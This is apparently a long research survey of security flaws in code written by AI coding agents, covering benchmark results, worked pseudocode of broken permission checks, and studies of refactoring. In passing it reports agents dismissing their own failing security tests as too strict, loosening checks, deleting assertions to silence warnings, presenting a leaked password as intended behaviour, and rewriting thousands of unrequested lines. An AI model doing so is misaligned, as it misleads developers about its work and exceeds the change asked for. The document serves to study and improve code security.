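The rates differ greatly by type of weakness. These figures pool all six models:

| Type of weakness | What goes wrong | Vulnerabilities | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | The program reads or writes memory it shouldn't | 24 | 77.5% | 34.3% |
| Path and file handling | A crafted file name or upload gets past the limits | 24 | 89.4% | 24.3% |
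| Injection | Input from a user runs as a command or query | 40 | 86.4% | 23.9% |
| Deserialisation | Uploaded data creates dangerous objects in the program | 7 | 96.8% | 19.0% |
| Access control | A caller does something without the right to do it | 24 | 91.7% | 18.3% |
| Input validation and limits | The program accepts input it should reject | 16 | 85.4% | 14.6% |
| Server-side request forgery | A user makes the server fetch something it should refuse | 7 | 89.7% | 2.4% |
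| Information exposure | The output contains data that should stay private | 8 | 88.2% | 0.7% |

The last two rates are 3 successes in 126 attempts and 1 in 144. In one class of access control vulnerability, users can reach another person's record by changing an identifier in the request, as Mallory does with invoices. On the seven vulnerabilities in this class, the agents' code worked in 98.4% of attempts and was also secure in 19.8%.

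Wu and colleagues explain the order by where the necessary knowledge comes from. A memory check concerns the code the agent is writing, and careful programmers include it without thinking about attackers. Policies on which data a response may reveal, or which addresses a server may contact, depend on how people will use the software and do not appear in the code.

In one case, from the image library libheif, the missing code had to follow a list of references from one image to another, and a malformed file could contain an empty list. Five of the six models handled the empty list. One of them, Qwen3.8-Max, never discussed the danger in its run but wrote a loop that stops when there are no references left to follow. The sixth, GPT-5.6-Sol, took the first entry without checking whether there was one, as the original vulnerable code had done, and its program crashed.

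The other case comes from syft, a tool that lists the components of a piece of software. The missing code was a nine-line structure holding a key and its password, with labels that determine whether each value appears when the tool prints its settings. All six models copied the labels of the neighbouring settings, so the tool printed the password, including in reports that its users publish. Changing two labels fixes this. None of the models mentioned that the value was a password. Claude Fable 5 ran the tool and reported the new section in the output as the intended behaviour.

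The explanation fits the top and bottom of the table better than the middle. Making deserialisation safe can be as local a change as adding a memory check, yet the agents did it about as rarely as they got access control right. Among injection flaws, they avoided the flaw in 34.7% of attempts when input could reach a system command, but in only 4.9% when it could run as program code. Familiarity with a particular danger probably matters too.

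The specifications may also partly explain some of the near-zero rates. The one for syft stated that the settings section appears in both kinds of output, and the agent had to notice that two of its fields shouldn't. A similar problem affected LocalAI, a server for running AI models that lets users install a model from an address they supply. The specification described how to turn an address that begins with "file://" into a path on the server's disk and read the file. All six models wrote code that reads any file the user names, including the system's list of accounts, while the official fix allows only files inside the models directory. A human programmer might have asked which files users should be able to reach, but the agents couldn't ask. However, the fixed code passes the same functional tests, so the agents could have chosen the cautious reading without failing them.

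### The YAML import

In one run, Kimi-K3 worked diligently but still left a security hole. The task was to rebuild a Java service that imports settings from a ZIP archive of files in YAML, a plain-text configuration format. The specification required the service to parse each file into a set of names and values but gave no parsing method.

The agent read eleven related files and wrote a class of 207 lines. The usual build tool needed the internet, so the agent found a way to compile the project offline. It then wrote its own test program, noticed that a corrupt archive would produce a success report with zero imported settings, and fixed the problem. The final test program made 33 checks, all of which passed, as did all 14 hidden functional tests.

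All four hidden security tests failed. The agent had parsed the files with the default mode of a common library, SnakeYAML, in which a tag in the text can name any Java class and make the server create an object of that class. An uploaded file could look like this:

```
timeout: 30                                  # an ordinary setting
note: !!java.io.FileWriter ["/srv/marker"]   # parsing this creates a file
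```

Whoever uploads the archive can write files on the server, and one of the hidden tests made the server contact an outside address. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the library's safe mode, which rejects the tags that allow this, and passed every test. Qwen3.8-Max and GLM-5.3 used the default mode, as Kimi-K3 did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also used the default mode, but its code didn't compile because it called a method that doesn't exist. The model had attributed the failed build to the network and reread its file instead of finding another way to compile it.

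Kimi-K3 tested bad input in the form of a corrupt archive, but it never tested an archive designed to do harm.

### What the experts found in 120 failed runs

Security experts read 20 failed runs of each model and looked for the cause. Wu and colleagues report the patterns without counting how often each one occurred, so they are best read as descriptions of typical failures:

- Kimi-K3 treated the specification as complete and did nothing it didn't mention. When its own tests turned up a security problem, it sometimes dismissed the test as too strict.
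- GLM-5.3 tended to allow everything when the specification was ambiguous, and it wrote some checks that no other code ever called.
- GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, vulnerability included, and occasionally replaced a strict check with a looser one.
- Claude Fable 5 copied remembered code word for word more than any other model. It also lost some attempts because Anthropic's safety filter rejected them.
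- DeepSeek-V4-Pro used wrong versions of library functions and wrote validation that validated nothing.
- Qwen3.8-Max mostly failed because its code ran badly, for example by freezing or taking far too long.

Most of the 150 vulnerabilities are public, so a model may have seen the flawed code in training, which makes the scores harder to interpret. An agent that reproduces that code from memory will fail for a reason that wouldn't apply to a new feature in a private project. Remembering the corrected version instead could improve an agent's score. The audit doesn't show which effect is larger.

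### Adding a security reminder

If the agents fail because nobody mentioned security, mentioning it should help. Wu and colleagues repeated all 450 tasks with four of the models and added one sentence asking for working code that was also "secure and free of any plausible vulnerabilities".

| Model | Works and is secure, without reminder | With reminder | Change in working code |
|---|---|---|---|
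| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.7% | 46.2% | −1.5 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 21.3% | 38.2% | +0.5 points |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 22.0% | 37.6% | +2.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 18.0% | 19.1% | −3.2 points |

Three models gained between 15.6 and 21.5 points, a large effect for a one-sentence reminder, and lost little or no functionality. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 1.1 points, or about five tasks, which could be chance. Even with the reminder, every model left most of the tasks insecure. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack some of the knowledge they need. That may be true of the tasks that stayed insecure. But GPT-5.6-Sol went from 111 secure solutions to about 208 with the reminder, so lack of knowledge can't explain most of the difference between its two runs.

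The reminder helped least when the rule was a policy, such as which fields are private or which addresses are off limits. For the three models that improved, the joint rate reached about 50% on memory safety, path handling and deserialisation, but the rates for server-side request forgery and information exposure remained among the lowest. Agents evidently can't infer such policies from a general request for security.

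SusVibes is less encouraging. Zhao and colleagues included a general security reminder in the prompt from the start, so their 11.8% rate already reflects its effect. They then tried two stronger hints with Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. In one, the agent had to choose the likely weaknesses from a list of CWE types before writing code. In the other, the prompt named the type of weakness that the security tests checked for.

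| Prompt | Works | Works and is secure |
|---|---|---|
| General reminder only | 57.0% | 11.8% |
| Agent first picks likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% |
| Prompt names the actual weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% |

The joint rates amount to 22, 27 and 28 solutions across the 186 tasks, so the hints added five or six that were both correct and secure. But some solutions that had been correct and secure stopped working with the hints, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that the agent concentrated on security and neglected parts of the feature. Identifying the right weakness also didn't guarantee secure code. The agent picked about seven weakness types per task, and where its working code was insecure, its picks had still included about 56% of the correct types.

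Several differences could explain why one sentence had a much larger effect in LSCBench. Its models are newer, and its baseline runs included no reminder. Zhao and colleagues report no runs without a reminder, so the effect of their first one is unknown.

### Why these rates don't describe everyday code

Every task in LSCBench, SusVibes and SecureVibeBench is based on a place where somebody once made a security mistake, and most code is not like that. LSCBench is harder still, because Wu and colleagues ranked the public vulnerabilities by difficulty and took the hardest ones in each language. The rates estimate how often an agent avoids a known security mistake on tasks like these. They don't measure how common such tasks are, so they don't show that three quarters of all code from agents is insecure.

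*SWE-chat* (2026) ran a code scanner on real projects before and after each saved change and counted the new warnings. Changes left to an agent added 0.47 warnings per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 for changes people wrote alone and 0.15 for joint work. At the agents' rate, a change as long as the average function task in LSCBench would add about 0.07 warnings. But the two measures aren't interchangeable. Scanners raise false alarms, and because they look for known patterns, they can easily miss an absent ownership check like the one in the invoice handler. People may also give agents different work from what they do themselves, so the fourfold gap doesn't prove that agents caused the extra warnings.

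The benchmarks are also poor evidence on whether agents are worse than people. The researchers chose all 105 SecureVibeBench tasks because the developer's original change contained a vulnerability. The human score is therefore zero by construction, and an agent's score of 23.8% doesn't show that it is better than people. Chen and colleagues come closest to a comparison in their data on scanner warnings. Of all the agents' solutions, 4.9% worked and resisted the known exploit but triggered a warning that the code before the change did not. The figure fell to 2.6% when the researchers compared the solutions with the developer's version instead. That suggests people's code triggers some of these warnings too, but it doesn't give a success rate for people. None of the studies by Chen, Zhao, Wu and their colleagues reports how other developers would do on the same tasks. Finding out would require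 giving the specifications to programmers who don't know the old vulnerabilities and running the same hidden tests on their code.

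## Login and permission checks

An ownership check protects an invoice only if it runs before the action, is made against the right invoice and applies to every caller. A coding agent can therefore add the missing check to the download handler and still leave Alice's invoices open to Mallory.

Consider a request to delete an invoice, which only the owner may do. A correct handler takes four steps:

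```
handle DELETE /invoices/{id}:
    user = current_user(request)               # 1. authenticate
    if user is None:            return 401
    invoice = database.find(id)                # 2. load the object
    if invoice is None:         return 404
    if user != invoice.owner:   return 404     # 3. authorise
    database.delete(invoice)                   # 4. act
    return 204                                 # success
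```

Step 3 compares the caller with the invoice's owner, so the handler must first identify the caller and fetch the invoice, which lists the owner. Between steps 2 and 3, the program holds an invoice that the caller may have no right to access, and it must do nothing else with it until step 3 succeeds. The download handler follows the same steps, except that step 3 also allows the accountant and step 4 returns the PDF.

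### Five faulty handlers that pass the owner's test

The next five handlers all contain an ownership check and pass an acceptance test in which Alice deletes or downloads her own invoice. They can also pass the simplest security test, which logs in as Mallory, makes the same request for Alice's invoice 1041, and checks that the service answers with a refusal.

One way to go wrong is to act before checking:

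```
    database.delete(invoice)
    if user != invoice.owner:   return 404
    return 204
```

The order makes no difference for Alice. Mallory gets a refusal, but the invoice has already been deleted. A test that checks only the response would still pass, so the test must also check that invoice 1041 is still in the database afterwards.

The handler can also check one identifier and act on another, which is easy to do when the number appears both in the address and in the body of the request:

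```
    invoice = database.find(request.address.id)
    if user != invoice.owner:   return 404
    database.delete(request.body.id)
```

The service's own web page sends the same invoice number in the address and the body. Mallory writes her own request, with her invoice number, 1042, in the address and Alice's, 1041, in the body. The handler checks that Mallory owns 1042, then deletes 1041. Only a test that sends two different numbers will catch this.

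In the next version, the check runs only if somebody has logged in:

```
    if user is not None:
        if user != invoice.owner:   return 404
    database.delete(invoice)
```

Mallory just logs out and tries again. The test that catches her is the same delete request without a session.

A cache, which keeps copies of recent responses to save work, can let a download bypass the check:

```
handle GET /invoices/{id}:
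    if cache.contains(id):   return 200, cache.get(id)
    ...                      # authenticate, load, authorise
    cache.put(id, pdf)
    return 200, pdf
```

Once Alice has downloaded invoice 1041, anyone who requests it gets the cached copy. A test catches this only if Alice requests the invoice before Mallory does, because the ownership check rejects Mallory's request while the cache is empty. Moving the cache lookup below the ownership check fixes the fault.

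The last handler runs its checks in the right order but returns different error codes:

```
    if invoice is None:         return 404
    if user != invoice.owner:   return 403
```

This is the leak described earlier, and a test can catch it by comparing the responses Mallory gets for Alice's invoice and for an unused invoice number. Some services reasonably accept this leak, depending on their threat model. The other four faults are hard to defend under any threat model that includes Mallory.

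### Complete mediation and fail-safe defaults

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out design principles for secure systems, two of which apply here. One of them, complete mediation, requires a system to check that every access to every object is authorized. The first four handlers break this principle because each lets some request reach an invoice before or without checking that the caller may access that invoice. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, since permissions can change in the meantime. The handler with the cache is worse because it applies the result of Alice's check to Mallory.

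Under fail-safe defaults, a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. The handler that skips the check for logged-out callers does the opposite: it names the people to refuse and lets everyone else through. The safe version has one path to the deletion and refuses everything else:

```
    if user is not None and user == invoice.owner:
        database.delete(invoice)
        return 204
    return 404
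```

Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this principle by comparing how mistakes get noticed. If a system grants access only by explicit permission, a mistake tends to lock out someone who should get in, and that person soon complains. A mistake in a list of whom to exclude tends to let someone in, which normal use may never reveal.

Acceptance tests likewise catch a handler that wrongly refuses Alice, which the agent then fixes, but miss one that wrongly admits Mallory. Fail-safe defaults therefore turn many permission mistakes into functional failures, which agents are good at finding. These defaults don't help with the error codes, because Mallory never gets an invoice in that case.

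### Fifteen applications from five agents

Claude Code wrote the third of these faults into a shopping site. 21CTO's *Do AI Coding Agents Introduce Critical Security Flaws?* reproduces the code, which handles requests to delete a product. If the caller has logged in, the code checks that the caller is an administrator or the product's seller. If the caller hasn't logged in, it skips the check and deletes the product. A seller who was refused permission to delete a rival's product could therefore delete it by logging out and trying again.

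The site was part of a comparison by the security firm Tenzai. According to SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*, Tenzai had five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit and Devin) build the same three applications from identical prompts, and found 69 vulnerabilities in the 15 resulting applications. The abstract of a talk on the study at AppSec Day Israel (2026) gives the total as 70. According to the abstract, Tenzai combined three static scanners, which examine code without running it, with attacks by AI agents, and a human verified every finding, which makes the count more trustworthy than a raw list of scanner warnings.

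xhack-net's blog post *Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Replit, Devin. Tenzai's Head-to-Head Test of Five Vibe-Coders* breaks the 69 flaws down by agent. Each agent's three applications contained between 13 and 16 flaws, a range too narrow to rank the agents. The post also describes a permission check that Codex wrote for a shop's orders. The code checked that the caller owned the order only if the caller had the role "shopper", so users with any other role could read everyone's orders. Like the product deletion code, it checked only the callers it listed and let all others through.

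The agents handled basic permissions reasonably well but struggled with more complex rules. Tenzai's prompts contained no security guidelines, but the talk abstract says the agents had trouble with authorisation "despite clear and detailed guidance in our prompts". Some of these flaws therefore violated access rules stated in the prompts, so incomplete prompts can't explain all of them.

Tenzai also found that four of the five agents wrote code that accepted orders for a negative number of items, and three wrote code that accepted products with a negative price. The prompts hadn't ruled out either. These flaws are closer to the omissions in the previous section, although a programmer with experience running a shop would probably have thought of them.

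The agents did very well at avoiding classic injection flaws. None of the 15 applications had an exploitable SQL injection, in which hostile input becomes part of a database command, or an exploitable cross-site scripting flaw, in which it becomes a script in another user's browser. The agents consistently used parameterised queries, which pass input to the database separately from the command. They often failed to clean up input before displaying it, but their web frameworks made it harmless. Tenzai's explanation is that agents do well where a standard protection already exists. Frameworks don't come with application-specific permission rules, such as which seller owns which product.

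This doesn't necessarily conflict with the low injection scores in LSCBench. That benchmark consists of past security mistakes, and its injection category includes system commands and program code as well as database queries. Tenzai's agents were building ordinary web applications, where the usual way to query a database is also the safe one.

Some protections were missing almost everywhere. One was protection against cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a hostile web page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request. If the invoice service accepted deletions from an ordinary web form, Mallory's page could submit that form from Alice's browser. The request would pass all four steps of the correct handler because it comes from Alice's session. To stop this, the service must also check that the request came from its own page, for example with a secret token in the form. According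 to xhack-net, none of the 15 applications had working CSRF protection. One application limited repeated login attempts, but Tenzai's hacking agent got around the limit by forging a header that states the caller's network address.

Tenzai sells AI-based security testing, so it benefits if people worry about these flaws. It also had no human-written applications for comparison. It later tried general security instructions, added requirements and self-review, which fixed many of the problems but not all, according to AppSec Day Israel's abstract. The abstract gives no figures.

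### Checks that some requests never reach

Agents can also write a correct check and then fail to connect it to part of the application. In March 2026, DryRun Security, which sells a code review tool, published a study of Claude Code, Codex and Gemini. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* reports that each agent built a web application for tracking children's allergies and a multiplayer racing game. The agents worked through a series of pull requests, which are proposed changes to a code base, and the prompts gave no security guidance.

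The game had two ways to communicate with its server. Ordinary requests get one response each, while a WebSocket is a connection that stays open so that both sides can send messages at any time. All three agents wrote a correct login check for ordinary requests, and none of them applied it to the WebSocket. In outline, the result looks like this:

```
ordinary request:             require_login, then run the handler
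request to open a WebSocket:  accept
```

Players normally log in before they open the game, so playing it won't reveal the gap. To catch it, a test would have to open a WebSocket without logging in and check that the server refuses it. This is another failure of complete mediation, and it is hard to spot by reading the login check because that code is correct.

The same thing happened with limits on repeated requests. Every code base contained a rate limiter, but no agent connected it to the application. Someone who searched the code for rate limiting might well conclude that the protection was in place.

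The agents' handling of login tokens shows a different problem. After a login, a server can give the user a signed token that proves who they are, and it signs these tokens with a secret key. All three agents wrote game servers with a fallback key in the code itself:

```
key = settings["TOKEN_KEY"] or "change-me"
```

The server uses a fallback key if nobody has configured one, which is convenient during development and helps the functional tests pass. But when the server is using the fallback key, anyone who knows it can forge a token for any player. A server built on fail-safe defaults would refuse to start without a configured key.

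DryRun found at least one vulnerability in 26 of the 30 pull requests, and 143 issues in total. Both figures come from DryRun's own product, and Help Net Security mentions no human check of the findings. Final scans of the six finished applications listed 53 issues. The allergy application had nine before the agents began, and Codex's finished version had eight. Broken access control appeared in both applications from all three agents, mainly as sensitive operations that required no login. One such operation in Claude's game could destroy data. It was added in the first pull request and was still there at the end.

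A similar gap was documented in 2025 in web applications generated by Lovable, a service that builds them from a description. These applications commonly let the user's browser query a hosted database directly, so the database needs row-level security, a set of rules about which users may read or change which rows. CVE-2025-48757, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, describes inadequate row-level security in versions of Lovable up to 15 April 2025 that let attackers without an account read or write the generated sites' database tables. Such a site can look correct in normal use because its own pages load only the data they display, but an attacker can bypass the pages and query the database directly.

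Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that each customer is responsible for protecting the data in their own application. That may be a fair reading of a contract, but it assumes customers know the rules are missing, and a working site gives them no reason to suspect this.

### A token for anyone who knows the identifier

An application can check a token correctly on every request and still give the token to the wrong person. In July 2026, the security company Sygnia reported such a flaw in a program that a financial institution had built largely with Claude. The institution managed $2 billion in client assets, according to *Sygnia finds AI onboarding flaw exposing client data* (Tarre, 2026).

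People who apply to become clients often stop halfway and return later, before they have a password. The program therefore had to give returning applicants a temporary access token. It identified each application by a GUID, a long identifier that is practically impossible to guess, and it treated knowledge of the GUID as proof of identity. Simplified, the handler did this:

```
handle request to resume an application:
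    applicant = database.find(request.guid)
    if applicant is None:   return 404
    return 200, new_token(applicant)
```

An acceptance test in which an applicant leaves and comes back would pass. But a GUID only identifies a record, and programs don't usually keep identifiers secret. A program may put a GUID in links, log files or messages to other systems. Anyone who obtained an applicant's GUID could get a valid token and read their identity documents, payment details and Social Security number, as well as the records of any co-applicants.

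The Next Web's *The AI wrote every security control. It skipped the question underneath* describes a program with expiring tokens, rate limits, an audit log and checks for suspicious activity. These protections would look reassuring in a review, but none of them established whether the person asking for a token was the applicant. In terms of the invoice handler, the program went straight to step 2 and used the object in place of the caller's identity.

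The developers could have avoided this with a more complete request. According to The Next Web, Sygnia recommends telling the agent that applicant identifiers are not secrets and that issuing a token requires independent proof, such as control of a verified contact channel. Sygnia also recommends tests showing that one applicant can't get access for another.

Sygnia found the flaw by asking a language model to check parts of the code for problems of this kind. So a model could recognise the mistake when asked about it directly, even though another model had helped make it. However, the evidence comes from one unnamed client, and outsiders cannot check it. Sygnia also launched a set of AI security services on the same day.

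### Faults in order that scanners overlook

Academic work offers a check on the security firms' findings. In a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *Security Analysis of LLM-Generated Web API Backends*, Khan (2026) tested GPT-5.2, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on five tasks: login, role-based permissions, file uploads, payments and webhooks (messages one service sends another when something happens). He examined the code with static scanners, automated attacks on the running programs and manual penetration testing, in which a person tries to break in.

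The static scanners mainly found configuration problems. Manual testing revealed insecure execution ordering, where the right operations run in the wrong sequence. This is expected, because a scanner that looks for dangerous function calls is unlikely to flag a handler that deletes an invoice and then checks who owns it, when each line is harmless on its own.

Khan also found mass assignment, in which a program copies every field of a request into a database record. If a user's record contains a role and the program lets users update their own record, a user can add `role = admin` to the request. The ownership check succeeds because the record belongs to the user. But users should be able to edit only some fields of their own record, and the program doesn't check which fields the request changes.

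DeepSeek V3.2's programs built successfully at a high rate and were also the most vulnerable. Some let users access other people's objects, the same fault as in the original download handler. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most trouble writing valid code, and its programs were safer but less functional. Three models are too few to show that working code tends to be less secure. Part of the pattern may also come from the measurement, because a broken feature often can't be attacked.

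### What agents get right about login

Writing login code is a more standard task than deciding who owns what, and the results are better in places. In *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) asked four tools for a small web application with registration, login and a private page. They tested GitHub's Copilot with two models, which made five configurations. Each configuration received four kinds of prompt. The first described only the functions, the second added the word "secure", and the third included a summary of login guidelines from NIST, the American standards institute. In the fourth, the researchers supplied the guidelines again and told the model to list which ones its earlier code met, then fix the rest.

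These are the numbers of configurations, out of five, that included each protection:

| Protection | Basic prompt | "Secure" added | NIST guidelines | After self-audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameterised database queries | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Session cookie hidden from scripts | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Lockout after repeated failed logins | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Automatic logout after inactivity | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

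Parameterised queries appeared without prompting, as in Tenzai's study, even though the researchers had ruled out a common kind of library that would have handled the queries safely. Lockouts and timeouts mostly appeared only after the researchers asked for them. Asking for a "secure and clean" system barely changed these four protections, whereas the more explicit reminder in LSCBench had a much stronger effect on most models.

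Singh and colleagues conclude that repeated prompting is strictly required for thorough protection, but they have only one result for each combination of configuration and prompt, which is too little to support that. The self-audit also gave the model a second attempt, so a second look of any kind might have produced some of the gain. Their CSRF test is hard to interpret because it sends a forged request to change a password, and none of the prompts asked for a page where users could change their passwords.

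For *The Security Decisions Claude Code and Codex Make*, Ong and Vikati (2026) had Claude Code and Codex each build the same application three times in FastAPI, a Python framework, and three times in Next.js, a JavaScript framework. The prompts said, for example, that users should see only their own jobs and that only administrators could delete users. Twenty-five tests covered stated requirements like these, and eight covered protections no prompt mentioned.

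With FastAPI, the agents passed 92% to 96% of the tests for stated requirements. Across both frameworks, they passed only about 40% of the tests for unstated protections. None of the 12 applications limited login attempts, but all gave the same response to an unknown email address as to a wrong password, so an attacker couldn't use the login page to find out who had an account. The fifth invoice handler had this kind of leak, which the agents avoided here without being told to. But DryRun's scans found it in the racing game's login feature.

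With Next.js, the pass rate for stated requirements fell to 73–75%. Ong and Vikati attribute about half of the drop to the loss of protections that FastAPI supplies automatically, and the rest to weaker code from the agents. Administrator access was one of the features that worked in some Next.js runs and failed in others, even though the prompt specified the restricted addresses and the exact error code to return to non-administrators.

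## Refactoring and repeated edits to existing code

An agent that edits existing code can remove a protection that already worked. This can happen even in a refactor, which restructures code without changing what it does, for example by renaming a function or merging duplicate lines. If $c(x)$ is the behaviour of the old code on input $x$ and $c'(x)$ that of the new code, a refactor promises

$$\forall x:\ c'(x) = c(x).$$

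In practice, a refactor is usually said to leave behavior unchanged if the tests still pass, but the tests cover only some inputs. If they only try actions that users are allowed to take, a refactor can remove a permission check without failing a test.

### A swapped decorator and a shared helper

Flask, a Python framework for web applications, uses decorators, which are lines beginning with `@` above a function. Suppose any employee with an account may see a page of monthly totals:

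```
@app.route("/totals")
@login_required
def totals():
    return show(monthly_totals())
```

Python applies the decorator nearest the function first. Here `login_required` takes the original function and returns a new one that checks for a login before calling it. Then `app.route` registers the new function to handle requests for `/totals`.

Now suppose an agent tidies the file and moves all security decorators to the top, so that `login_required` stands above `app.route`. Written as ordinary function calls, the change is:

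```
before:  totals = register("/totals", require_login(totals))
after:   totals = require_login(register("/totals", totals))
```

After the change, `app.route` registers the original function, which has no login check. Python still creates the checked version, but no web address leads to it, so anyone can read the totals without logging in. The route decorator should be outermost, according to the guide to view decorators in Flask's documentation.

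Every test with a logged-in user still passes, because both functions return the same page to that user. Even a test without a login can miss the fault if it calls `totals()` directly from Python. That name now refers to the checked function, which refuses the call, while the web address stays open. To catch the fault, a test has to request the web address without logging in.

The second example comes from the invoice service. Three handlers, for PDF download, CSV export and deletion, begin with the same four lines, which identify the caller and load the invoice. Each then makes its own permission check, since the accountant may read invoices but not delete them. A developer asks the agent to remove the duplication, and the agent moves the common lines into a helper:

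```
load(request, id):
    user = current_user(request)
    if user is None:      stop with 401
    invoice = database.find(id)
    if invoice is None:   stop with 404
    return user, invoice

handle GET /invoices/{id}/pdf:
    user, invoice = load(request, id)
    if not may_read(user, invoice):   return 404
    return 200, pdf_of(invoice)

handle GET /invoices/{id}/csv:
    user, invoice = load(request, id)
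    return 200, csv_of(invoice)
```

The PDF handler still checks authorisation, but the CSV handler no longer does. Alice can still download her invoice in both formats, so her tests pass. A security test in which Mallory requests Alice's PDF also passes. A reviewer who searches the file for `may_read` will find it in the PDF handler, and can't tell from the name `load` that callers of this helper must check authorisation themselves.

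Testing a refactor is easier than testing a new feature in one respect, because the old code can supply the expected answers. A tester can pick callers and invoices at random, send the same requests to both versions, and compare the responses. Mallory's request for Alice's CSV file gets a 404 from the old version and a 200 from the new one, so the fault shows up even if nobody has written down the ownership rule. The comparison can't reveal a flaw that both versions share.

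### What a scanner reports about refactoring

In *Quality and Security Signals in AI-Generated Python Refactoring Pull Requests*, Almukhtar, Ghammam and Ming (2026) studied 438 refactoring pull requests that agents had submitted to public projects. They ran Bandit, which scans Python code for risky constructs, on each changed non-test file before and after the change. Of the 2,528 files they could compare, 119 (4.71%) gained security warnings, 89 (3.52%) lost some, and the rest showed no net change. The most common new warnings were about risky habits, such as using weak random number generators, rather than serious vulnerabilities.

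This is mildly reassuring about the flaws that Bandit looks for, but it provides almost no evidence about permission checks. Bandit, like other scanners, looks for known patterns, and whether the CSV handler needs the missing line depends on the company's own access rules. The decorator fault is easier to detect automatically because the correct order is the same in every Flask application, so a scanner rule could check for it.

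A scanner can even count the loss of a check as an improvement. Suppose a programmer had written the ownership rule as an assertion, a statement that stops the program if a condition is false:

```
assert user == invoice.owner
```

Bandit warns about assertions because Python skips them when it runs in optimised mode. If an assertion guards a request, the proper repair is an ordinary `if` that refuses the request, but deleting the assertion silences the warning too. Almukhtar and colleagues examined 100 cases with especially large drops in warnings, though most of the warnings concerned code quality rather than security. They recorded 16 deletions of assertions and only 4 replacements with an explicit check. The counts don't show how many of the deleted assertions protected anything. The most common operation, with 42 instances, was deleting code, which they treat as ambiguous because it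 can remove either dead code or a safeguard. Moving code also distorts the results, since a warning that disappears from one file may reappear in another.

Maintainers accepted 322 of the 438 proposals, including 27 that introduced new Bandit warnings. OpenAI's Codex wrote 321 of the proposals, so the figures mostly describe one agent. The study has no human refactors for comparison.

### Refactoring that nobody requested

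Agents also restructure code when asked to fix a bug. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to delete three lines of unused code and instead changed 16,881 lines across 89 files. A reviewer would be unlikely to notice one missing `may_read` line in a change of that size.

That case is extreme. To find out how often agents mix refactoring with other work, Tian and colleagues analysed about 3,700 patches (sets of changes to existing code) that agents had written for 128 bug reports and feature requests in Java projects. None of the requests was mainly about refactoring. An automatic tool found refactoring in 21.43% of the agents' patches and in 36.72% of the developers' own patches for the same requests. Agents averaged 0.66 refactorings per patch and developers 1.75. Developers evidently mix in refactoring more often than these agents did, although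 they may have better reasons for it.

Agents' patches that included refactoring were less likely to compile, but refactoring had no statistically significant association with whether a patch solved the problem. A developer finds out at once when code doesn't compile, whereas a lost permission check produces no error message. Tian and colleagues' study shows how often agents restructure code unasked, but it measured compilation and test results rather than security, so it doesn't show how often that restructuring removes a protection. The patches also came from older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

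### Patches compared with developers' own

Sajadi, Damevski and Chatterjee (2025) measured security on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems from Python projects paired with the developers' own fixes. They ran three scanners on each changed file before and after the patch. When at least two scanners found new vulnerabilities in the same file, one of the researchers inspected the findings by hand and discarded those that posed no plausible threat.

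Across about 21,000 problems, patches from the model Llama 3.3 introduced 135 confirmed vulnerabilities and the developers' patches introduced 12. As a share of the problems, that is about 0.6% against 0.06%. The comparison favours the developers, because their projects had already accepted their patches, while nobody had reviewed the model's. Llama 3.3 is also an old model that worked without tools. The current version of the study also covers a newer small model, GPT-5.4 nano, and four agents that ran older models. It compares them on a smaller set of 2,294 problems:

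| Author of the patches | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Problems affected |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 2 | 2 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 | 3 |
| Llama 3.3 | 9 | 8 |
| HoneyComb | 2 | 2 |
| AutoCodeRover | 3 | 3 |
| SWE-agent | 4 | 4 |
| OpenHands | 44 | 11 |

Only the counts for OpenHands and perhaps Llama 3.3 are large enough to distinguish from the developers' two vulnerabilities. Three problems account for 35 of OpenHands' 44 vulnerabilities, and its patch for one of them was more than 500,000 lines long. The counts are low partly because the filter is strict. They also exclude most missing permission checks, for the same reason that Bandit misses them.

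Individual cases show how a fix can weaken security. In Django, a web framework with a layer that builds database queries safely, a sorting instruction had ended up in the wrong part of a query and caused an error. The developers fixed this by removing the instruction before building the query. OpenHands instead bypassed the safe layer and assembled the query as text, inserting the names of database fields directly, which made SQL injection possible. In another case, Llama 3.3 was asked for better password hashing and wrote its own hasher instead of upgrading the existing one. The new hasher used SHA-256, a fast function that makes it easier to guess passwords from a stolen database. Llama 3.3 also added a password check based on MD5, which is weaker still.

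In both cases, the model replaced a protected mechanism with a simpler one that provided the same visible function. Vulnerable patches also tended to touch more files, averaging 1.72 compared with 1.25 for all patches by Llama 3.3. But they contained fewer lines of generated code, so the length of a patch is a poor guide to its risk. Sajadi and colleagues report these as associations, and the counts don't show how many of the vulnerable patches would have passed the projects' tests.

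### Ten rounds of improvement

A small risk per edit can add up. If each edit has a 1% chance of removing a particular check and no later edit restores it, the chance of losing the check within 50 edits is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%. The actual risk depends on what the user asks for and whether anyone reviews the code between edits.

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, tested what happens without review. They started with ten C and Java programs in which scanners and experts had found no vulnerabilities. GPT-4o then revised each program ten times in a row, with the output of one round serving as the input to the next. Separate series used four kinds of request:

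| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it faster or use less memory | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" it, with no further detail | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

The average program had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the early rounds and 6.2 in rounds eight to ten. Shukla and colleagues report a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds but don't give the baseline. It can't be the original programs, which had none.

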